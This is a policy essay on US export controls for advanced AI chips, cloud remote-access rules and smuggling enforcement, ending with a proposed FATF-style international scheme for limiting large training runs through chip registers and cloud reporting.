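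The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended the easier, authorized status for chip designers to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval to use it, and could have kept it for only 180 days while waiting. A few days before the deadline, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. A designer that applies on the last day could keep its authorized status until late June 2027.

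The rule of 16 November 2026 closed some of the other routes. Foundries and packagers can generally no longer rely on a transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country group that BIS considers risky. They now also need a licence to transfer a 3A090.a chip to any country if its designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to National Law Review (2026). Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, which is not an eligible country, unless BIS has already approved them.

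Banks must judge their own customers, but under the foundry rule the government vets the most important customers once and every foundry uses the result. This gives foundries more certainty and removes much of their reason to turn away honest designers. It also favours established companies and makes a new designer's business depend on how quickly a small agency can review its application.

The rule would probably have caught the order behind the Huawei processor, since a Chinese designer could not have been approved or authorized and the die was too large to fall under the transistor limit. It would be less effective against a Taiwanese or European designer secretly working for a Chinese one. The foundry would have to identify the real owner, which shell-company providers have often failed to do when researchers tested them.

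### Selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These include the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips.

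The exporter must certify several things to qualify for this review:

- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample of each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users.
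- The buyer will check its own customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the deal, and it chooses the sample itself. These rules are stricter than those for the monitor of a penalized bank. The chips must also be exported from the United States, so those that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to be shipped to the United States first.

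Sales records are enough to check the volume cap. If Nvidia had shipped 300,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 150,000 to China. But the cap rises with American sales and isn't based on any judgment of how much computing power China should have. An agreement to limit computing power would need a fixed cap.

The last condition deputizes a Chinese company to enforce American law against its own customers. In its licence application, the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and describe how the buyer checks its customers. But once the chips are in a Chinese data center, American officials can inspect the site only if the Chinese government cooperates. BIS can punish the exporter for a false certificate or refuse its next licence, but it has much less power over the buyer.

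BIS wrote the H200 rule in just over five weeks and issued the foundry rule three months after the discovery in Huawei's processor. American law lets it change export controls without consulting the public first. FATF's crypto standard took far longer to reach firms. But BIS's speed also makes its rules less stable. The United States published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, in January 2025, said in May that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

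### Licences for five countries, and special terms for the Emirates

The November 2026 rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS thinks that too many chips sold there may end up in China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). It will review applications case by case, considering how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS. The rule also controls data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

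Sellers don't need this licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must report each sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists all parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Like a bank's cash report, it doesn't require the seller to judge whether the transaction is suspicious, and an international scheme could adopt much the same form. The reports don't cover sales to other buyers, but BIS learns about those from licence applications.

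The five countries are in a similar position to states on FATF's grey list. Their companies face more checks because of weaknesses in national enforcement, and better enforcement should make licences easier to obtain. The Commerce Department can add other countries. It will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. But one government chose the five, partly for its own foreign policy reasons, and they have no agreed action plan for getting off the list.

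The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security moved it into a more favourable group of countries, citing its military partnership with the United States. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced that the UAE government and certain companies could receive AI chips without a licence. Morgan Lewis explains that the exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on an approved list of government agencies, subsidiaries of some large American cloud companies, and two Emirati AI companies. The approval of those two companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies", a phrase the rule doesn't define.

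Approval doesn't relieve sellers of their other duties, so a sale to an approved company is still illegal if the seller knows the company will pass the chips on to a forbidden user. The list of approved companies depends partly on diplomacy. BIS tied it to an agreement in which the Emirates promised to match their AI investments at home with investments in the United States. A listing system for an international AI agreement would be less credible if countries could bargain for exemptions in this way.

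### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, more than twice the 60,000 chips in the forbidden training run described earlier, though smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist worked mainly from press reports and other public evidence, and had to make assumptions about how much of the trade remained hidden.

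In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that April. This minimum for one short period can't be converted into a yearly total. Nvidia disputed that diversion was widespread and said that building data centers from smuggled chips made no sense because the company would not service them.

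Both estimates rest on better evidence than the UN's figure for criminal money, because reporters can see contracts for servers. Inspectors could improve the estimates by choosing a random sample of past sales and asking the buyers to show them the chips, each of which has a serial number. If they found 95 of every 100, the authorities could estimate that about 5 percent had been diverted, whereas no bank supervisor has a comparable estimate for laundering. BIS does carry out such visits, but it has few officers abroad, and a few years ago it had only one for all of Southeast Asia.

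Chip smugglers generally use shell companies, false statements about the final user, and resale through several countries. Money launderers use the same methods, and in both cases an honest firm dealing with the first buyer may see nothing wrong. But chip smugglers must also move heavy equipment past customs officers, which gives investigators more chances to find it.

### Penalties on chip firms and smugglers

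BIS can impose a civil fine of up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from exporting, which could put a chipmaker out of business. Deliberate violations are crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

| Case | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence, maker of chip-design software (July 2025) | Supplied design tools to a Chinese military university on a US blacklist | Agreed to plead guilty and pay about $140 million |
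| Hao Global, Texas trading company, and its owner (December 2025) | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips | Guilty pleas |
| Applied Materials, maker of chipmaking machines (February 2026) | Shipped machines through South Korea to the Chinese foundry SMIC without licences | $252 million penalty |
| Three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder (March 2026) | Allegedly helped to divert servers with advanced chips to China | Criminal charges; prosecutors did not charge the company |

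Cadence is the clearest example of the knowledge standard. Its Chinese subsidiary sold to the university using another name for the customer. According to prosecutors, a sales manager at the subsidiary told colleagues to avoid the university's real name in English because the matter was too sensitive. Some employees concealed the customer's identity from the rest of the company, but the company was still responsible for what they knew.

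The Bureau of Industry and Security's $252 million penalty against Applied Materials was about twice the value of the shipments, the most the law allows. But it was only about two weeks' profit for the company, which earned roughly $7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Neither Applied Materials nor Cadence sold AI chips. As with banks, the punishment came years after the violations. Cadence's, for example, ended in 2021.

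The Supermicro indictment alleges that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At roughly $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 10,000 chips, as many as Grunewald and Fist's lowest estimate for all of 2024. If the allegation is true, that estimate is probably much too low.

The limit of twice the transaction's value makes the chance of detection important. A seller with a profit margin *m* on a forbidden sale worth *V* gains *m* × *V* and risks a fine of 2 × *V*. If *q* is the chance of being caught, the fine deters the sale only when

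*q* > *m* / 2

A 5 percent chance of being caught deters a distributor that earns 10 percent. Deterring a chip designer that earns 70 percent takes a 35 percent chance, which BIS is unlikely to achieve with so few inspectors. The possible loss of export rights also helps deter a company like Nvidia, though the reluctance that protected HSBC might protect it too. Prison for the owner is a more credible threat to a small trading company that can close and reopen under another name.

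Political signals also affect deterrence. Prosecutors announced the Hao Global case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. A jury may find it harder to see the harm in smuggling a chip that the government is willing to license for a fee, even though selling without a licence remained a crime and the rule that followed set conditions that smugglers don't meet.

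## What export controls already require of clouds and data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them. US rules required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, but a data center in Malaysia could buy the chips and let customers in Shanghai use them over the internet. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that one Singapore company, Megaspeed International, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to China itself.

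The gap arose because export law controls goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but a rented chip stays where it is while the customer's data travels to it and back. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

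A rented chip is nevertheless easier to control than a sold one, because the cloud company can cut the customer off at any time.

### Early proposals for checking cloud customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who rent more than a set amount of compute, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. Officials would adjust the threshold as frontier models changed, so that most researchers and businesses would never reach it. Egan and Heim thought this could be more precise than a ban on selling chips, because a cloud company can also limit how much compute each customer uses. They recognised that other countries would have to adopt the scheme too, or customers could move to foreign clouds.

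In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader duty to identify customers. American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resold their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and the account's beneficial owners. They would also have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses customers logged in from. A student in Kenya renting one server would have gone through the same process as a company renting thousands of chips. The reporting duty mentioned earlier was part of the same proposal and would have required companies to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks.

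Commerce never issued a final rule. The reporting duty lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order. The identification duty rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term, so the government could presumably revive that duty.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, gives cloud companies four roles. As securers, they protect customers' models and data from theft. As record keepers, they store information about who uses how much compute and make it available to the authorities. As verifiers, they check whether customers' activity complies with the rules, and as enforcers, they restrict or end service to customers who break them. Companies already have good commercial reasons to be securers, because customers will leave a cloud that lets their models be stolen. They have much less reason to be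 enforcers, because they lose revenue from every customer they cut off, so regulation matters most for that role.

### How section 744.24 works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closed much of the rental gap. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the center gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips in a group. As with chip sales, the restricted countries are China, Macau and others under a US arms embargo, and a company whose ultimate parent is in one of them also counts as restricted. BIS will decide licence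 applications case by case.

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to Kaarna, a hypothetical cloud company in Finland. The server maker must first find out how Kaarna checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If Kaarna can't or won't answer, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the server maker knows of a forbidden use. The server maker must then resolve the doubt, obtain a licence or abandon the sale. BIS puts the burden of proof on the supplier, as it does in the foundry rule.

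If Kaarna's answers are satisfactory, the server maker can ship the chips without a licence. It must also warn Kaarna that certain later uses would need one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A year later, the Irish subsidiary of a Shanghai company asks to use 1,000 of the chips. Kaarna must now get a licence itself, although the chips will stay in the same racks. BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer of the chips, even if the company holding them had no part in the original export.

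The duty also extends to customers of customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), BIS's preamble covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides a model to one. On this reading, a French developer that trained a model on Kaarna's chips and then sold it to a bank in Shanghai could create a problem for Kaarna. Kaarna would have to ask its customers who their own customers are, and perhaps rewrite its contracts to get an answer.

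Banking rules do not go this far. FATF explained in 2016 guidance that a correspondent bank must assess the bank it serves but need not routinely check that bank's customers. It issued the guidance partly because uncertainty on this point was encouraging large banks to drop small ones. Chip suppliers could similarly refuse small data centers with poor customer records, since the rule does not penalise unnecessary refusals.

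Here is how the rule seems to apply to several arrangements involving H100s, if the supplier or operator knows the facts:

| Arrangement | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A Shanghai company rents 1,000 chips in Finland | Yes |
| A French company rents 1,000 chips in Finland to train a model for a Shanghai company | Yes |
| A Shanghai company rents 500 chips at each of two linked data centers | Yes |
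| A Shanghai company rents 500 chips from each of two unconnected clouds | Apparently not |
| A Shanghai company rents 1,000 chips in Virginia | No |
| A Shanghai retailer uses 1,000 chips only to recommend products | No, if the supplier reports it to BIS |

Data centers are "linked" if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. This stops an operator from avoiding the limit by dividing a large customer's order among its own buildings. But nobody has to add up what a customer rents from unrelated companies, so a Shanghai company could still split its order among several clouds and stay under the limit at each.

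### How much computing power the limit allows

National Law Review calculated that 758 of Nvidia's H100s, 334 of its newer B200s or 223 of its B300s would exceed the limit. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 758 H100s and the equipment around them need about one megawatt. BIS's May 2025 guidance had concentrated extra checks on data centers above 10 megawatts, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

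The limit can be converted into the time a training run would take. TPP multiplies speed by the length of the numbers, so on 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second

Chips rarely reach their full speed in training. If they achieve 40 percent of it, the group performs 300,000 trillion (3 × 10¹⁷) operations a second, and a run of 10²⁴ operations takes:

10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 million seconds ≈ 39 days

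| Size of training run | Time at the limit | Where the law uses this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 39 days | |
| 10²⁵ operations | Just over a year | The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk above it |
| 10²⁶ operations | More than ten years | California's SB 53 covers developers above it |

A restricted company therefore can't train a model at the size California regulates without going over the limit, unless it rents from several clouds. But it can still train a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same TPP and slower connections. At that rate, 758 chips would finish in about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments,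 and the best models have improved a lot since. But better algorithms will let the same number of operations produce a stronger model each year.

BIS defines the limit by how many chips a company can use, regardless of how long it uses them. A company that rents 4,000 H100s for one day exceeds it, while one that rents 750 for a year does not, even though it gets almost seventy times as many chip-hours. A limit on chip-hours would match the harm better, and cloud companies already bill by the hour. BIS may have chosen to count chips because a supplier has to decide whether it needs a licence before the chips are in use, when nobody knows how many hours customers will buy.

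The rule also leaves unclear whether an operator must add together the chips rented by separate customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If ten unrelated Chinese companies rent 100 chips each from Kaarna, the total is over the limit but no single company is. A cautious operator would count them together, and so might turn away the eighth small Chinese company because of what the first seven had rented.

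### Existing customers and recommendation systems

Data centers that were already supplying a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, though it probably means more than the 12,000,000 limit. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists other unanswered questions, including what BIS will consider in its case-by-case review and what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no reply.

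That last possibility is serious because BIS has already postponed its deadline for chip designers, partly to give itself more time. The public can comment on the remote-access rule until 19 January, which leaves BIS about four weeks to correct any mistakes before the licence deadline.

A supplier doesn't need a licence under section 744.24 if the data center provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", the kind that online shops and social media use to rank, filter or suggest products and content. BIS considers such systems less dangerous. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new text, images, software or other content. The supplier must also tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute it uses and what checks the supplier has made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

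Katten also found that BIS's preamble conflicts with the exemption itself, because the preamble lets operators serving recommender systems continue for only 90 days without a licence. Even without that conflict, the exemption would be hard to police. The same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight, and the operator would have to notice the change.

### What a cloud can see without reading customers' data

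A cloud company can use the billing and operating records that Heim and colleagues had in mind to work out a job's size more easily than its type. If a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 30 days, the company can calculate from the bill that the chips performed at most about 10²⁵ operations, or about 4 × 10²⁴ if they ran at 40 percent of full speed.

Cloud providers can often infer the type of job from how the machines behave. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so traffic among them is heavy and regular for weeks. When a company uses a finished model to answer users' questions, smaller groups of chips work separately, and their load usually rises and falls with the time of day.

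| What the cloud records | What it can show | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | The most computing a customer could have done | Divide the work among several clouds |
| Traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one job | Add meaningless traffic, or use methods that exchange data less often |
| Electricity use over time | Whether the load is steady or follows users' habits | Run pointless calculations at quiet times |
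| Payment details and login addresses | Who the customer claims to be and where it seems to be | Use a shell company and route logins through another country |

Customers who hide a job by adding pointless calculations must pay for the extra chip time. But a government-backed developer might accept that cost, and these signals have not been tested much against customers who are trying to deceive.

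What the company can see also depends on what it sells. If it runs the training software itself, it can see almost everything about the job. In a "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets a whole machine and installs its own software, so the company sees little beyond the hardware, the network and the electricity. A colocation provider may see only the electricity and the total traffic leaving the building. Some recent chips, including the H100, can encrypt a customer's work while it is running. This protects trade secrets from the cloud company, which can still see how many chips the customer uses and for how long.

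None of these signals shows who will receive the finished model. Kaarna could measure how much computing its French customer used, yet know nothing about the customer's contract with a bank in Shanghai. To meet that part of its duty, it would need documents and promises from the customer, as banks do from theirs. Katten advises operators to require customers to state what they will use the chips for, to ban resale to restricted companies, and to reserve the right to inspect, suspend and terminate. A dishonest customer could still sign such terms, but they would give the operator grounds to act once it learned the truth.

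The 12,000,000 limit is therefore fairly easy to check within one cloud, but the rule on customers' customers requires the kind of judgment that has caused banks so much trouble. BIS could have kept most of the benefit by applying that rule only to customers above a certain size.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all parts of the rule. For years BIS advised that a company supplying computing capacity was not exporting anything. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed the new powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law.

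BIS can reply that it is controlling what happens to an exported chip, and it has long restricted how foreign buyers use American goods. This argument is strong when a supplier ships new chips to a data center it knows will serve Chinese customers, but weaker when BIS says Kaarna makes a "transfer" by accepting a new customer for chips it has owned for a year. Congress's failure to pass the bill is weak evidence either way, because legislators often clarify powers an agency already has.

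A court may not settle the question soon. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts it from the usual procedure for challenging federal rules. A company might therefore have to break the rule and raise the argument in its defence, which few firms that need Nvidia's next generation of chips will want to do.

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will still have to interpret the unclear passages and process the licences.

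BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. It now interprets its 2023 rule on supplying restricted companies as covering chips in a third country if a restricted company remotely uses more than half of the data center's computing power. National Law Review notes that this will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting.

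Nvidia had already told data center operators in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. A center can meet this requirement and still exceed the new limit, or the reverse. If Chinese customers use 600 of a center's 1,000 H100s, they are under the new limit, but the center fails Nvidia's requirement because they use more than half of its compute. If they use 40,000 of 100,000, the center meets Nvidia's requirement, but their use is more than fifty times the new limit.

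The older test may be even stricter for bare-metal rentals. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) suggests BIS might apply the test to each piece of equipment. A Chinese company that rented a single server would then be that server's only user, and the operator would need a licence regardless of the deal's size.

### American data centers, privacy and operators abroad

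National Law Review points out that section 744.24 does not reach data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. The rule would not stop a Chinese company that loses access to 1,000 chips in Finland from renting 1,000 in Virginia. American investigators could demand records from a cloud company in Virginia and order it to end the rental more easily than they could in Finland. But no general rule requires the company to identify its customers, a duty the 2024 proposal would have imposed.

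The rule also raises privacy problems. Kaarna must describe its customer checks to a server maker, which must be able to pass the information to BIS. European data-protection law covers the names of any individuals in those records, such as beneficial owners. The customers' names are also commercially valuable. A chipmaker could learn which companies rent from which clouds, and some chip designers run clouds of their own. It would be safer for the data center to report in confidence to an official, as banks do, and for the official to tell the supplier only whether it could go ahead.

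Operators abroad may also face conflicting demands. BIS claims authority over them because they hold American chips, and has threatened restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in its technology cooperation with other countries and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A 2021 Chinese law lets companies in China sue those that help carry out foreign sanctions against them. An operator in Malaysia that cut off a Chinese customer to satisfy BIS might therefore be sued in a Chinese court.

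BIS has most influence over operators that want more chips, because suppliers ask about an operator's customers only at the time of a sale. An operator that already has enough chips must still apply for a licence if it takes on large Chinese customers, but if it doesn't, BIS would have to discover those customers itself, and it has few officers abroad. In 2024 BIS had a better way to check, because it offered foreign data centers a special authorization that replaced individual licences. According to Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?*, an applicant had to submit its customer list and security plans, then send regular reports and accept on-site inspections. The November rule abolished that program along with the rest of the AI Diffusion framework, leaving foreign operators with stricter duties and BIS with one fewer way to check whether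 they carry them out.

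## Using deputized firms to enforce an international AI agreement

American export controls make chip sellers and cloud companies act against customers that the US government distrusts. An international agreement would require more of these firms, because they would have to act against violators from every country, including their own.

### Who would copy FATF, and which parts

The most recent case for copying the FATF comes from one of its former officials. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure around the world, whereas nuclear weapons came from state programs with identifiable facilities. She would start with norms on risks that governments already agree about, then turn them into criteria for judging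 results, since technical rules would be obsolete within months. Panels of public and private experts would assess companies and states, and those that met the criteria would gain access to markets. She thinks a US-China understanding is essential, but that only a broader coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

Wagman doesn't say what chipmakers or cloud companies would have to do. Criteria based on results are also hard to apply. Ronald Pol complained that FATF's "outcomes" mostly measure activity. A cloud company can't tell from a goal such as "safe AI" which customers to refuse.

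Shankar (2024), in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, focuses more on how FATF grew. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, launched in 2023, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but China takes no part in it. FATF also began with the G7 and later admitted China, so Shankar hopes the Hiroshima process can spread in the same way, with regional bodies adapting its standards. He would have national AI safety institutes cooperate as financial intelligence units do. He doubts that FATF's lists would work for AI, because the G7 would have to agree on AI policy and data protection before it could cut a country off from advanced AI or cloud computing.

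China joined FATF 18 years after its founding, which would be a long time for an AI agreement to go without the country with the second-largest AI industry. Financial intelligence units have information to exchange only because banks must send them reports. AI safety institutes would need reports from deputized firms to do the same work.

The legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner, who wrote the chapter on finance in Microsoft's 2024 volume, compared FATF with the Basel Committee, which sets capital standards for banks. FATF has had more trouble winning compliance, partly because laundering happens in many more countries than have large international banks. By that reasoning, an agreement on compute should be easier to enforce than FATF's standards, since few countries make advanced chips. But Skinner also warned that outside interests can capture the officials who write such standards,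 because these officials answer to no legislature and the public can't easily find out who sits in the working groups.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to proposing FATF's whole method. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. To be certified, a country might have to license developers and any data center with more than, say, 1,000 AI chips. A licensed data center could not supply unlicensed developers, and would have to account for every chip it bought and report customers who trained frontier models. These rules would deputize data centers, although the paper doesn't use the word.

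Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. Normally each government has to decide to punish a violator, and each hopes another will do it first. If the ban were already in every member's law, a government that wanted to spare a friend would have to get the international rules changed. They admit that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left. The ban on chip exports is more practical than the import ban, which would be hard to apply because a car designed with uncertified AI looks like any other car.

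*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty modeled on arms control. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than DeepSeek used for V3, and require approval for runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, would have to be in a declared facility open to continuous inspection. The United States and China would lead the governing council, each with a veto, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. Governments would check compliance, but they would rely on companies' sales records to find the chips. Scher and colleagues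 accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

### One scheme, from the limit to the appeal

A workable scheme could combine parts of these proposals with duties that banks and chip sellers already have.

| Step | Rule | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed limit | No training run above 10²⁶ operations, counting later training of the same model | Scher and colleagues' draft, with a higher number |
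| Technical standard | Suppliers report any owner who uses more than 700,000 H100-hours in a year | The $10,000 cash report |
| National law | Each state makes these numbers binding, sets penalties and bans chip sales to states that lose certification | Recommendation 10; Trager and colleagues |
| Duties on firms | Sellers register each chip's serial number and owner; clouds count hours and refuse violators; data centers report tenants with large power loads | Export controls; Trager and colleagues |
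| State reviews | Foreign inspectors check a random sample of registered chips every year | Mutual evaluations |
| Sanction | Chip sales to the state first need individual licences, then stop | Grey and black lists |
| Appeal | An independent official reviews each refusal within ten working days | Britain's ombudsman |

The limit of 10²⁶ operations is only an example, and the largest training runs have probably passed it already. Governments would have to negotiate the actual limit. They should count all the training a model receives, because otherwise a developer could stop just below the limit and resume a month later.

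The reporting threshold follows from the limit. At 40 percent of its full speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run at the limit takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

A developer with 60,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 49 days. Suppose it rented 1,000 chips from each of 60 clouds, and clouds had to report any customer that used a tenth of the limit, or 7 million H100-hours. Each cloud would take more than nine months to reach that threshold, so none would report the run in time. If the threshold were a hundredth of the limit, or 700,000 H100-hours, all 60 clouds would have to report after 29 days, almost three weeks before the run became illegal. They would send their reports to a national unit, which could share them abroad through a hub like the one outlined earlier.

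Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body make urgent changes to thresholds. A change would take effect at once and expire after 30 days unless the council approved it. An agreement enforced by firms could use the same procedure, but it should not penalize cloud providers for failing to apply a new threshold during those 30 days, because they can't update their billing software immediately.

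Taiwan could take part without signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Trager and colleagues suggest that small countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the international body to monitor their firms. The reviews should cover every member with a significant stock of chips, including the founders, to avoid FATF's pattern of listing mostly weak states.

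A country cut off from new chips would lose nearly half its share of the world's compute within a year if chip designers kept shipping at their late-2025 rate. The sanction would also harm the country's hospitals and universities, which is a reason to start with individual licences rather than a ban.

### Appeals for refused customers

Compute suppliers have less reason than banks to drop honest customers. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer has paid a cloud about $1.4 million by the time it reaches the reporting threshold, while an account like Harrow Plant's might earn a bank $500 a year. A supplier may still refuse customers that come from countries it considers risky or that compete with its own research division.

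A cloud provider should have to tell customers why it refused them, unless investigators have asked it not to. The customer could then appeal to an official in the country where the chips are, similar to Britain's ombudsman. In the earlier example of 1,000 large customers, the software wrongly flagged only 20, so one small office could hear every appeal.

If the official cleared the customer, no regulator could later punish the cloud provider for serving it. This would free cloud providers from the main incentive that makes banks too cautious. National units would also have to delete their record of the refusal. While the appeal was pending, the provider could keep serving the customer on a few hundred chips, which can't complete the large runs the agreement forbids. Even a successful appeal would not make up for the delay, since a competitor might release the same product while a start-up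 waited a month for its chips.

States would also need an independent appeals process, which FATF lacks. A government facing the loss of its chip supply could challenge the reviewers' findings before a panel of arbitrators from countries with no stake in the case.

### Four violations

Suppose a smuggler uses shell companies in three countries to buy 10,000 H100s, in 20 orders of 500, to ship to a country outside the agreement. The sellers check each buyer and may find nothing wrong. Inspectors can then use the register to visit a random 5 percent of orders soon after delivery and ask to see the chips. They have a 64 percent chance of picking at least one of the smuggler's 20 orders (1 − 0.95²⁰). One missing batch would lead them to the shell company and probably to its other purchases.

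Prosecutors in the countries where the smuggler operated would bring charges, and regulators would fine any seller that had ignored red flags. A government that kept letting chips disappear would do badly in its review. The smuggled chips would still be hard to recover, though, and the register would not include chips that smugglers had moved before the agreement began.

**A developer behind a front company.** If the developer that spreads 60,000 chips over 60 clouds used one front company, the national units would catch it after 29 days by adding up the hours under the same owner. They could then order the clouds to pause the jobs. A careful developer would instead set up 60 companies and pay 60 people to pose as their owners. Some clouds would probably accept these companies as customers without finding the real owner.

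The units would then have to notice that 60 new companies with no obvious business had each rented 1,000 chips in the same month. Cloud providers could help by recording when a customer's machines exchange large amounts of data with machines at another provider, since a training run split across several sites requires such exchanges. Once investigators had identified the developer, its home country would prosecute it. A provider that had counted the hours correctly and reported on time would face no penalty, even though it had served the violator.

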